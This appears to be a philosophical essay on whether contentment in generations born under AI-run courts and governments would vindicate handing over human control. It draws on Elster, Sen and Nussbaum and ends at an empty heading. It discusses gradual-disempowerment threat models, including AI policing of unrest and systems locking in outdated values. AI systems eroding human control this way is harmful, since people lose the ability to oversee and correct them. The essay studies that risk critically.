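# Adaptive preferences and shifting baselines in generations born into AI-run institutions

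## The question and its terms

An adaptive preference is a want that a person has formed or altered to fit the options available. Philosophers and development economists use the idea to explain why people in poor circumstances often say they are satisfied. A shifting baseline is a standard of comparison that moves because each generation takes the conditions it first knew as normal. Ecologists use it to explain why people who live beside a depleted sea may not think it is depleted. Both ideas apply to a future that AI researchers have begun to describe, in which one generation hands the running of its government, economy and culture to AI systems, and its descendants, who have known nothing else, are content.

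A hypothetical woman of thirty-five in such a future is healthy, her children's school is good, and her street gets its repairs on time. When she had a dispute with her landlord, a court settled it in an afternoon, free of charge, and she could follow the reasons in the judgment, which an AI system wrote. AI systems also draw up the city's budget, as they have every year since before she was born. She votes, and the people she votes for approve what the systems propose. She has never seen a person decide a court case or a budget, and when she learns that people once did both, she reacts much as a patient today does on learning that barbers used to perform surgery.

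The court and the budget office in this scenario are AI-run institutions, meaning offices, firms, courts, schools or agencies in which AI systems make most of the decisions that people used to make. She lacks, or may lack, human control, which is people's effective power to set an institution's aims, contest its decisions and change how it works. She belongs to a later generation, born after the handover. The choosing generation is the people who decided on the handover or let it happen. The definition includes those who let it happen because, on the best-known account, nobody ever has to decide on it.

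### Gradual disempowerment

That account comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They suppose only that AI keeps getting better and cheaper, and that firms, ministries and households keep making locally sensible choices to use it, with no sudden machine takeover. This may lead to what they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps.

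The argument begins with why large institutions serve people as well as they do now. People have some explicit control over them, through voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. On this account, more of their control is implicit. A state depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can delay or refuse to comply. In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms have to make things that people want. Nobody designed this implicit control, which is a side effect of institutions needing human labour and thought.

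If AI does the work, the side effect disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI profits starts to resemble a rentier state, which lives on oil income and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If the state shares out AI profits among people who no longer earn wages, they come to depend on it for their income just when it has stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues remark that implicit control is hard to appreciate "because we have never seen its absence". The woman in the example has the opposite difficulty because she has never seen such control.

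They describe a harsh ending, in which people can no longer secure land, energy or food against AI competitors, and a mild one, in which crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve while citizens find that they have less and less influence. The puzzle about contentment is sharpest in the mild ending. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also allow that permanent disempowerment could coexist with survival and material prosperity, but they do not count delegation as disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. Whether the woman is disempowered therefore depends largely on whether anything would happen if she and her neighbours asked for a human judge, which we cannot learn from her satisfaction.

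Culture makes the account harder to state. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. In a footnote, they grant that culture shapes wants as well as reflecting them, and that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a central source of meaning wrong or incomprehensible. Once AI systems produce most of the stories, lessons and conversation that children grow up with, alignment can rise either because institutions give people more of what they want or because people come to want what institutions already provide. The definition doesn't distinguish between the two, so by that measure a contented later generation might live under the best-aligned institutions in history. The footnote adds that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is probably right, but it makes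 welfare the standard instead of satisfied wants, and so requires an account of what welfare consists of for people who are already satisfied.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a darker version, in which citizens still vote and governments still allocate budgets, but AI makes the real decisions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The loss stays invisible because it is gradual and each step has a respectable technical reason. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 with the standard ones. These figures come from a numerical simulation, so they depend on its assumptions and are little evidence about any actual government. Sahoo also expects AI systems to freeze the values of the 2020s while human values move on, so that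 by 2050 the systems work against what people then want. Later generations would then have plenty to complain about, if they could see the cause. This cuts against the worry about contentment, since contentment can spread only if people's wants follow the institutions.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind treat society as passive. Gradual scenarios do have feedback loops, Jedlička says, but only ones that speed the decline. They leave out the social processes that might slow, split or reverse it: how people interpret a technology, organised resistance, open conflict, and the different institutions of the European Union, China and the United States. Examples of resistance include English textile workers breaking power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers breaking threshing machines in the 1830s, and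 the Writers Guild of America demanding protective rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička therefore expects a branching future, with some countries or factions loyal to AI and others hostile to it, rather than a smooth global decline.

This seems a fair criticism of the forecast, since Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised opposition beyond suggesting that AI policing could forestall it. But the Luddites were defending something they already had, so their example tells us much more about what the choosing generation might do than about people born after AI-run institutions are in place. Jedlička also concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, which limits the example even for the choosing generation.

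Jedlička leaves the outcome for those people open. One experiment cited in the paper, by Nozawa and colleagues, placed warm, touchable robots in homes with young children. Although the robots could not speak, the children formed strong bonds with them within days and used them as a source of security while their mothers were away. Children who grow up with far more capable systems might become attached to them and later defend them, but they might also rebel. Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, holds that people who see a valued freedom under threat feel driven to restore it. The person must both value the freedom and notice the threat. Teenagers easily meet both conditions when given a bedtime, but it is much less clear that someone who has never heard of a human-run treasury would value the freedom to set budgets or notice a threat to it.

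### How far the handover has gone by late 2026

Albania has gone furthest in name, by including an AI system, Diella, in its government as a "minister". *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026), published by the public broadcaster on 17 November 2026, reported on Diella's presentation of a new model for centralised state purchasing. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports that work on building the system was only about to start, and that Prime Minister Edi Rama stressed in a speech that decision-making would remain human. In the same speech, however, he placed the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids under Diella's supervision. An official who signs at the end of that process still decides, but most of the choices that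 could have changed the outcome are made earlier.

The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, a report by the news agency ANI (2026), describes a programme to convert half of government operations, services and tasks within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step work on their own. The programme covers strategy and policy as well as public services, under the motto "Human leads, AI enables". This is a target, and nobody yet knows how much of the decision-making humans will keep.

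*State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that American state governments already use AI to process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits, where processing can mean sorting and drafting as well as deciding. In California, judges are testing an AI assistant. In *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) warn that people will not know whether it is reviewing their case. That weakens human control even if the judge makes every decision, because people cannot contest the use of a tool they do not know about.

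There is also pressure to go further. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who wants AI tools to do the work and then report back, within tight limits on what they may touch. He was talking about computer systems, not benefits or trials, and an adviser at the border agency disagreed with him. Rojas's reason was that the department no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop, not that machines judge better. That is close to the reason Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

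None of this adds up to an AI-run institution in the full sense, let alone a society of them.

### What contentment could show

Two questions about the woman with the landlord are easy to confuse. The first is whether people like her would in fact stop missing human control, a prediction that psychology and history can bear on. The second is what their contentment would prove, which is a judgement that no survey of later generations could settle, however many of them were happy.

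The judgement covers three claims that people tend to make together. Her contentment might be evidence that she lives well. It might make the present rule legitimate, giving the institutions a right to govern her as well as the power to. Or it might justify what the choosing generation did. One of these claims can be true without the others. A kindly guardian can give a grown woman a good life without having any right to run it. Even if she and her fellow citizens freely endorsed their courts, and so put the courts' authority over them beyond reproach, the original handover could still have been reckless, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely was reckless. A choice can also be reasonable given everything people knew at the time and still turn out badly for their grandchildren. The handover raises a further complication, because it helps to form the people whose approval is supposed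 to vindicate it.

### Why people might not complain

Observers infer contentment mostly from the absence of complaint, but people keep quiet for different reasons. Their wants may have adapted, shrinking to fit what is on offer. Or they may not know what earlier people had, because each generation takes its own starting point as normal and so doesn't notice the loss.

Or they may be hiding what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for cases where people misrepresent their wants because of what they expect others to think or do. Suppose ten citizens all privately want human judges back, and each will say so in public once enough others have. One will speak alone. Two need two others to have spoken, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. An observer sees one person complaining and nine who seem satisfied. Now suppose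 a bad ruling makes one of the pair who needed two others willing to speak after only one. She joins the first complainer, the two of them bring in a third, three bring in a fourth, and this continues until nine of the ten are complaining, though nobody's private opinion of human judges has changed. Jedlička cites Kuran for the related observation that revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them.

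Speaking out first could be very risky in an AI-run state, given the ability to predict and shut down unrest that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Over generations, people may also stop having the doubts that earlier generations concealed. Kuran argued that doubts people never voice drop out of public discussion and eventually out of private thought. For example, if parents keep quiet about the old courts, their children might grow up without ever hearing criticism of the new ones.

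The remaining possibility is that people have compared the arrangements and judged the new one better. Human courts are slow and expensive, and some are corrupt. Someone who has read the records and tried both kinds of court might well prefer the AI court, and no evidence could disprove a theory that treated every such person as deceived.

In principle, different tests could distinguish these explanations for why people do not complain. A secret ballot should reveal concealed discontent. Good archives, or a visit to a country that kept its human judges, should unsettle people who did not know about the alternative. Adapted preferences are hard to tell from considered ones because they may persist even after people learn about the alternative and get a real chance to choose it. Most populations would presumably contain a mixture, which affects how far their silence is evidence that they live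 well. Silence that conceals discontent is no such evidence, but people who know nothing of the past may still really enjoy their lives.

Nobody can run these tests yet. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the oldest children born since its release are four, and humans still mostly run the courts and treasuries around them. For now there are only partial analogies, including poor people who did not report their own deprivation, fishers working a depleted sea, citizens who grew up under censorship, and subjects of rulers whose grandfathers had seized the throne. Each group resembles the later generation in some respects and differs in others, so the argument has to proceed case by case.

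## Elster's fox: wants that shrink to fit what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster built the modern theory of adaptive preferences on this story, first in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams, and then in a book, *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983). He was criticizing versions of utilitarianism that judge an arrangement by how far it gives people what they want. A utilitarian of this kind would say that the fox loses nothing by being shut out of the vineyard, since he doesn't want the grapes. But his indifference comes from being sure he cannot have them. Because the arrangement produced that indifference, it is a poor reason to think the arrangement is good.

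Elster's argument rules out the fox's lack of interest in the grapes as a reason for keeping foxes out of vineyards. It does not affect other reasons, which may be excellent.

### Neighbours of adaptation

Many wants that respond to circumstances have nothing wrong with them, so Elster spends much of the chapter distinguishing adaptation from processes that look like it.

One is learning. A farm labourer may earn less than a factory worker but still prefer to stay in the country. If he moves to the city, he may come to prefer it. Perhaps he has learned what city life offers, and his new preference deserves more weight than the old one because he now knows both. Or perhaps he has only got used to the city and would prefer the country again after a year back on the farm, in which case his preferences mostly reflect where he has been living.

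In precommitment, people restrict their own options because of what they already want. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. In adaptation, the restriction comes first and shapes what people want. Elster notes that precommitment can turn into adaptation, as when a couple comes to want to stay because leaving is hard. Something similar could happen between generations. If the choosing generation made its handover difficult to undo, that might be precommitment on its part, but its grandchildren would inherit the restriction without the want that led to it.

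People's desires can adapt to their circumstances without anyone manipulating them. The political theorist Steven Lukes described shaping other people's desires as perhaps the supreme exercise of power. Elster agrees that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but denies that this benefit explains the contentment. He argues that constant frustration is hard to live with, so subjects relieve it themselves by wanting less. He draws on the historian Paul Veyne's study of the ancient world, where subjects glorified their rulers although the rulers had not planned it. So if a later generation were content under AI-run institutions, that would not prove that any person or machine had set out to make them content.

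Elster has the most trouble distinguishing sour grapes from character planning. In character planning, a person such as a Stoic or a Buddhist notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately tries to want less. The fox's wants change without his awareness, through what Elster calls a drive. The results can also differ. For example, a man in a less than perfect marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may learn to appreciate the one who accepted him. Sour grapes usually takes the first form, devaluing what is out of reach, and it tends to go too far, leaving people meeker than their situation requires.

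Lastly, wishful thinking changes what a person believes about the situation, whereas adaptation changes how much they value it. Someone passed over for promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, or that the top job isn't worth having. Only the second is adaptation. Richard Holton remarks in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* that the fable blurs this distinction, because the fox is mistaken about the grapes, when he could have stopped wanting them without believing anything false.

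### Two tests

One way to tell whether a want is adaptive is to bring the option back. If somebody lowers the vine and the fox wants grapes after all, his indifference was probably adaptation. If he had learned something about grapes, he would still not want them. Elster treats this reversibility as the main practical way to tell adaptation from learning, though an imperfect one, since addiction also produces wants that persist when circumstances change back.

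He adds, tentatively, a stricter condition that a person's preferences must meet to count as autonomous, or really the person's own. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options, and let P₁ and P₂ mean "strictly preferred to" when each set is the one on offer. Then there should be no pair of options x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Elster allows a preference to fade into indifference, or grow out of it, but not to reverse. A fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries has no reason to switch that order when he gives up on grapes. In Elster's grimmer example, a free man ranks freedom first, being a concentration camp prisoner second and being a guard last. Once he is in the camp and can no longer be free, he ranks being a guard first, freedom second and being a prisoner last. Elster would have credited him with truly Stoic self-mastery if he had become indifferent between freedom and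 imprisonment but still refused to be a guard.

The other test is whether the person was free to do otherwise. If I want to do something, am free to do it, am free not to do it, and know all this, then a lack of choice cannot have produced my want. Advertising or addiction may still have produced it, so passing the test rules out only one fault. Failing it isn't conclusive either, because people can have good reasons to want the only thing on offer. When someone fails it, Elster suggests looking at their other wants. If a citizen wants a dozen things she cannot have, her wants probably don't shrink to fit what is available.

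The freedom test can miss a want that formed while an option was closed and persists out of habit after it opens. Elster seems aware of this. He ends the chapter by arguing that ethics needs history, citing Aristotle's view that in judging an act we must also ask whether the person had a choice at some earlier stage. We therefore learn less about a woman's preference for AI courts by offering her a human judge at forty than we would if she had grown up with both human and AI judges.

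### The Industrial Revolution

Elster's main example is the question of whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. He imagines three states of society: life before industry, industrial life as it actually developed, and a further state in which industry's benefits are larger or reach more people. He ranks the three without giving figures, but invented figures make the structure easier to see.

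| Total satisfaction | Before industry | Industry as it came | Industry with wider benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by pre-industrial wants | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Judged by industrial wants | 30 | 70 | 90 |

Before industrialization, people want little and rate their lives at 100, because they have the best life they can imagine wanting. Their great-grandchildren, born after it, rate their own lives at 70 and the old way of life at 30, so they would hate to go back. But they can see that they might have more, which they rate at 90, and they are less satisfied than their great-grandparents were.

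A utilitarian who only ranks states, without measuring satisfaction, cannot say whether the Industrial Revolution was an improvement, because people preferred the old life before it and the new life after it. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would conclude that it was a mistake. Elster finds this unacceptable because it would mean that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. He compares it to solving social problems by handing out tranquillisers. On his reading, industry released people from adapted wants, and this brought discontent. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought pre-industrial life cosy and romantic but "not worthy of human beings".

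Elster concedes one of the example's weak points. American soldiers in the Second World War were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where it was more common, possibly because they had come to expect too much. If the workers of 1850 were unhappy for the same reason, a utilitarian could discount their unhappiness as the result of a false belief and still welcome the factories. Elster offers two replies but doesn't fully trust either, and he acknowledges a gap in his argument.

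Brian Barry, who reviewed the book for the *London Review of Books* in 1983, asked who could make the comparison, since hardly anybody was alive in both 1750 and 1850. He imagined asking a man in 1850 whether he would swap places with Joe Higgins, who lived a century earlier. The man might well answer that he would find Higgins's life tough, but that it would probably have been all right if he had grown up as Higgins. Barry also asked why unsatisfied wants should count against a society at all. If only satisfied wants count, people who want more and get more are better off.

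The question about Higgins applies equally to a handover. Eventually, nobody alive will have lived both before and after it. The example also shows what adding up satisfaction would imply for a handover. People who had human control and lost it would be frustrated, their descendants would want less and get it, and total satisfaction would recover as the frustrated generation died. If Elster is right that the discontent of 1850 doesn't prove the factories were a mistake, then a later generation's contentment doesn't prove that a handover was right.

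### What is wrong with adapting

All this assumes that adapted wants are less autonomous than others, but every want has causes, and Elster never quite says why these are different. Barry observes that most people acquire a taste for what they can get and lose it for what they can't, and asks why they shouldn't. Britons presumably cared more for knick-knacks and less for poaching in 1850 than in 1750, and that doesn't seem irrational. In the book, Elster admits that he treats autonomy as whatever remains after we discard the wants that bad processes have shaped. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can tell which processes are bad.

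The fox's change of mind is unconscious, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with it, because getting hungry or sleepy is unconscious too. Nor does it help to say that the change comes from a lower drive rather than a considered wish about what to want, because the considered wish can be the suspicious one. Colburn takes an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, of a wife who suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes because her upbringing taught her to want to be obedient.

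Colburn's repair starts from a definition of autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Covert influence undermines autonomy. An influence is covert if it explains a person's want only as long as the person doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. People who learned that they wanted ice cream only because of the frames could not go on wanting it in the same way. They would have to find another reason or treat the want as an alien craving. Likewise, the fox cannot believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that his only ground for the belief is that they hang too high. The Stoic, by contrast, knows exactly why he wants less and continues to want less.

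This is a better account than Elster's own, and it changes the verdict on some later generations.

Suppose the woman who took her landlord to an AI court says she likes such courts because she grew up with them. She can say so without embarrassment and go on liking them, as people do with the food of their childhood. Familiarity of that kind is not covert. Her school lessons would be a covert influence if they had worked on her as the frames worked on the audience, so that she would stop trusting the courts once she learned how she came to trust them. On Colburn's view, then, we should judge the later generation's wants by how people acquired them, and one way to check is to explain this to people and see whether the wants survive. The check is only as good as the explanation, and Colburn grants that the account will not persuade anyone who doubts that autonomy is important.

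In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey (2010) defends much of what Elster condemns. The Hellenistic Stoics and Epicureans saw that wanting what one cannot get brings disappointment, anxiety and wasted effort. Dropping such a want is often wise, even when it takes no more deliberation than burning an old lover's photographs. Nobody pities adults for giving up the childhood wish to fly. Breakey thinks the fox's error is to move from "I would do well not to want those grapes" to "those grapes are not worth wanting".

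That distinction limits what an adapted preference can justify. A woman in an illiberal society may reasonably decide that she does not want a career, and others should respect that decision in how they treat her. If she concludes that careers are also wrong for her daughters, whatever opportunities they may have, she has made the fox's mistake. Similarly, people who come to accept AI-run institutions have a reason to live contentedly under them, but not a reason to deny their children the alternative.

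Breakey also questions whether people could adapt to every loss. People facing widespread powerlessness tend to sink into helplessness instead of finding new things to want, so they may always need control over some part of their lives. If so, a later generation without any control would not be content. But someone who can choose her work, friends and home has control over part of her life even if she has no say in the city's budget.

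### The contented slave

Isaiah Berlin had faced the same problem and concluded that freedom depends on which options are open to a person, including options the person has no present wish to take. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a slave who had learned to want only what his master allows would be free. Berlin wrote, in a line that Elster quotes, that on this definition "I could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them".

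The philosopher Philip Pettit turned this into a short proof in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). Suppose one of two doors is locked, and a person is free as long as she wants the open one. Then someone who wants the locked door could free herself by changing her mind. But a prisoner does not become free by coming to like prison, so the locked door must limit her freedom whichever door she wants. Pettit adds that she cannot free herself by charming the doorkeeper either, because an option that depends on his goodwill is not securely hers. By that standard, good treatment by an AI court would not be secure if the people under it could not hold it to account.

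Elster thinks Berlin reaches his conclusion too quickly. Conditioning a slave is manipulation, but a person who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can get has some claim to be free in the Stoic sense. That claim may hold if freedom is a state of mind, but human control is a power, and the Stoic's training does not give him more of it.

### A fox that never wanted grapes

Elster's mechanism requires that the fox wanted the grapes before he despised them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the mechanism as a non-conscious reaction to the pain of having a desire one cannot fulfil. A person born after the handover who has never wished for a human judge has no such pain to relieve, so there is no reason to expect the fox's exaggerated scorn from her. Breakey's defence does not apply to her either, since it covers people who notice that they are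 failing to get something and stop wanting it.

Only the people who live through the handover resemble the fox. They would have a motive to decide that human courts had always been dreadful, and they might teach this to their children as history. The children would then believe it without ever having wanted human courts themselves. If they were wrong, they would hold an ordinary false belief, which good records could correct.

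Even without such teaching, people may not want something valuable. In their introduction to the 1982 volume, Sen and Williams observe that a person may not desire freedom because of "lack of experience, or social conditioning", and that this does not make freedom worthless. Martha Nussbaum later widened the idea of adaptive preference to include lifelong habituation, in which people may never have wanted what they lack.

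Elster's two tests apply better to later generations than his mechanism does, because neither test requires a person to have been frustrated. We can still ask whether these people are free to use a human court and whether they know it. Berlin's and Pettit's arguments also apply to them in full, because an option can be closed even to people who have never tried to use it.

The reversal test also remains usable, but its results mean something different. The fox who gets his appetite back returns to a want he had before. If the woman tries a human judge for the first time and prefers him, she has no earlier want to return to, so she is more like the farm labourer who discovers the city. Elster holds that preferences learned in this way should guide policy. If she tries both and goes back to the AI court, her preference has at least survived a comparison, although one hearing before a human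 judge in middle age is little experience compared with a lifetime of AI courts.

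## Widows in Bengal who did not call themselves ill: contentment as evidence of well-being

In 1944, the year after a famine killed two to three million people in Bengal, researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the countryside around Singur, near Calcutta, and asked people to rate their own health. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy* (Karavolas, 2017) reports that 45.5% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", and other accounts give figures as high as 48.5%. Among widows, 2.5% called themselves ill and none chose "indifferent".

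The economist Amartya Sen made the survey well known because he thought these answers contradicted the facts. Widows were traditionally among the worst-off people in Bengal and were often undernourished, yet hardly any of them reported poor health. An official who assigned doctors based on complaints would have sent nearly all the doctors to the men.

A widow could give that answer without changing her mind as Elster's fox does. If she had been tired and short of food since girlhood, she may have thought that this was what being well felt like. She is therefore more like someone born after a handover to AI than the fox is.

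### Other ways to read the survey

Suppose people call themselves ill when their health falls below a personal cut-off. A survey records only whether each person is below their own cut-off. The widows' answers could then mean that they were healthier than the widowers or that they had lower cut-offs. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* raises the same problem for present-day surveys, whose users compare regions and periods in which people may understand the question differently. Telling which explanation is right requires separate information about people's health. For this, Sen's argument, as writers usually retell it, relies on the general condition of Bengali widows, not on medical examinations of the women who answered.

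The two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to perception. Jensen reports in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* that about 55% of Indian women over sixty are widows, while about 15% of the men are widowers, partly because wives are younger and partly because men remarry more often. The men still widowed in Singur may have been the ones too old, poor or sick to find another wife. The famine may have killed the frailest widows. And a widow who depended on her in-laws for food might have known she was ill and decided not to tell an official, which would be what Kuran calls preference falsification. I doubt any one of these explains a gap of more than forty percentage points, but together they could explain a good part of it.

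Later research supports some distrust of self-reports. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's answers with their own diagnostic test results and found that the answers substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. Hypertension often has no symptoms, though, so people can miss it without having adapted to anything. Asking people how they feel can still be useful. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, which found that in most studies self-ratings improved predictions of who would die.

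These findings are compatible, because a woman's rating can reflect how well she is doing by the standards of people like her and still be a poor guide to how she compares with people who have different standards. Those standards can also change. In India's National Sample Survey of 2004, illness was 13% more common among older widows than among older widowers. This was a different population sixty years later, but the result suggests that widowhood itself does not keep women from reporting illness.

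Sen made a larger comparison of this kind in the *British Medical Journal* in 2002. Kerala had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state, about 74 years, and also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where lives were short and medical services poor, had one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. By self-reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three and the United States the sickest.

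Part of the pattern must come from diagnosis, since people who see doctors learn the names of their complaints. People who live longer also have more years in which to be ill, although Sen says that Kerala's higher rate of reported illness held within age groups. Sen also thinks that someone who grows up among untreated disease may take preventable symptoms as normal. The Bihar figures are better evidence for this than those from Singur, because life expectancy measures health without relying on anyone's opinion of it.

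### Satisfaction as a measure

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen counts happiness among the things that make a life go well, so this man has something of value. But Sen doesn't think we can conclude from the man's happiness that he is doing well.

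Getting what they want is weak evidence that people are doing well, because what people want depends on what they can hope for. Defeated people may lack the courage to want what luckier people confidently want, and satisfying the few wants they have left achieves little. They may still value what they have stopped wanting. Sen sees no contradiction in a person saying that she values something and has learnt to be happy without it. He therefore treats desires as evidence of what people value, useful in some contexts but badly biased when we compare the deprived with the comfortable.

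The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash has pointed out that Sen's claim differs from Elster's. Elster asks whether a want is autonomous, which depends on how the person came to have it, while Sen asks whether satisfaction is a good measure of how someone's life is going. A man could become content through deliberate Stoic training and still be underfed. Similarly, the woman who took her landlord to an AI court might know exactly how she came to trust such courts, go on trusting them, and still lack something that matters.

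Sen looks instead at what people can do and be. He defines a capability as a real opportunity to do or be something valuable, whether or not the person uses it or wants it. Income is no substitute for this measure, because a man who has more money and eats more than his neighbour doesn't have the higher standard of living if a parasitic disease leaves him more undernourished.

Contentment may also make a person worse off. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) treats a household as a bargain between people who gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. In John Nash's model of bargaining, each side's gain is how much better it does than if cooperation broke down, and the solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two gains. Sen argues that people bargain over their interests as they perceive them, so someone who attaches little value to her own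 well-being will tend to get less of it.

An invented example shows how this can work. A husband and wife have twelve portions of food to divide, and neither eats if they fail to agree. If he gets *h* portions and each cares only about their own, the product of their gains is *h*(12 − *h*), which is largest when they take six each. Now suppose she values every portion he eats at a third of one she eats herself. Her perceived gain is (12 − *h*) + *h*/3, and the product is largest when he gets nine portions and she gets three. Her perceived gain is then 3 + 9/3 = 6, the same as under the even split when she cared only about her own portions. A satisfaction survey would show no change in her satisfaction, although she is eating half as much.

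Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her other goals, so he wouldn't call her concern for her husband a mistake. He says only that her husband's dinner cannot nourish her. He also remarks that inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived". The effects can be large enough to show in population figures. When Sen wrote, India had 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had 102. At Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women.

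All of this evidence concerns goods that the deprived people presumably wanted. A Singur widow might have denied that she was ill, but it is hard to imagine her saying that illness was fine. A later generation, however, could know all the relevant facts about who runs its courts and budgets and not mind. To say that this generation is badly off, we need a reason to think that human control is good for it as well as a reason to distrust its satisfaction.

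### Vasanti, Jayamma and the list

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers such a reason in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Vasanti, a woman in the Indian city of Ahmedabad who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti didn't like the abuse, but she thought it was part of a woman's lot. Jayamma, in Kerala, carried bricks at a kiln, where women did heavier work than the men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum also met women in Andhra Pradesh who had lived without electricity, teachers or a bus service and had not thought this bad, "that being the only way that they had known".

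Karavolas doubts that all these are adaptive preferences. On her account, a person who prefers something must at least not protest against it, but the Singur widows didn't prefer illness to health. They were wrong about their condition, and she thinks Vasanti was too. Her point about the word "preference" is fair, but it does little to weaken Sen's argument, which requires only that people can misjudge how they are doing. It is harder to say that Jayamma was mistaken about her circumstances, since she knew what she carried and what she earned.

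The women in Andhra Pradesh had not given anything up, so they are examples of the lifelong habituation that Nussbaum adds to Elster's account. But everyone grows up wanting roughly what their surroundings offer, so she needs a way to tell harmful habituation from the ordinary kind. She argues that this requires an account of what people have a right to expect in the central areas of life. That would include safety from violence, for example, but not the ability to fly like a bird.

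Her list has ten items: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and "control over one's environment". The last has a material half, covering property and work, and a political half, which she explains as "being able to participate effectively in political choices that govern one's life".

### Would the contented generation be deprived?

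A later generation could have every item on the list except the political half of the last one. Its members would be healthy, safe and educated, have friends and leisure, and own their homes. They would vote, but their votes wouldn't change what AI systems decide.

These people are deprived by Nussbaum's standard. She sets a minimum for each capability, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, so excellent hospitals don't compensate for a vote that has no effect. She also requires that people be able to participate effectively in political choices, which the institutions can't satisfy just by holding elections. This doesn't mean that these people have bad lives overall. They lack one thing they are owed, but in other respects they may be luckier than almost anyone in history.

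The strength of that verdict depends on how Nussbaum's list is defended, and the defences she has given over the years don't support political control equally. In 1992 she argued that such a list sets out what makes a life human. Political control fits this defence badly, since most people who have ever lived had no effective say in how they were ruled, and their lives were plainly human. Her later defence is that citizens with very different religions and philosophies could all accept the list as a basis for their constitution. But a later generation might not accept political control as part of the list, and we can't ignore its refusal without giving up the defence. Ingrid Robeyns, in the chapter on LibreTexts, notes that the capability approach sometimes amounts to an account of well-being as satisfied desire. If people decide for themselves which capabilities matter, adaptation can affect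 the list as easily as it affected the widows' answers.

Nussbaum also notes that people who gain a capability such as literacy rarely want to give it up. Human control looks like an exception, because in the scenario the choosing generation had it and let it go. That would count against putting it on the list if they gave it up deliberately, after seeing what both arrangements were like. But if they lost control through thousands of small purchases and staffing decisions, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, the loss tells us very little about what they valued.

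I find a more practical argument stronger. Sen has long argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because a government that has to face voters and newspapers has a reason to act. If he is right, political control works partly as insurance. People who have gone forty years without needing it may be entirely satisfied, just as a householder without fire insurance may be satisfied until there is a fire. Their satisfaction is good evidence that the AI budget office has worked well so far, but poor evidence about what would happen if it began to fail them. The later generation can see the force of this argument without already caring about self-government. But if AI institutions could reliably detect and correct their own failures, control would be worth less as insurance, and its defenders would have to argue that it is good in itself.

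### Is it disrespectful to say so?

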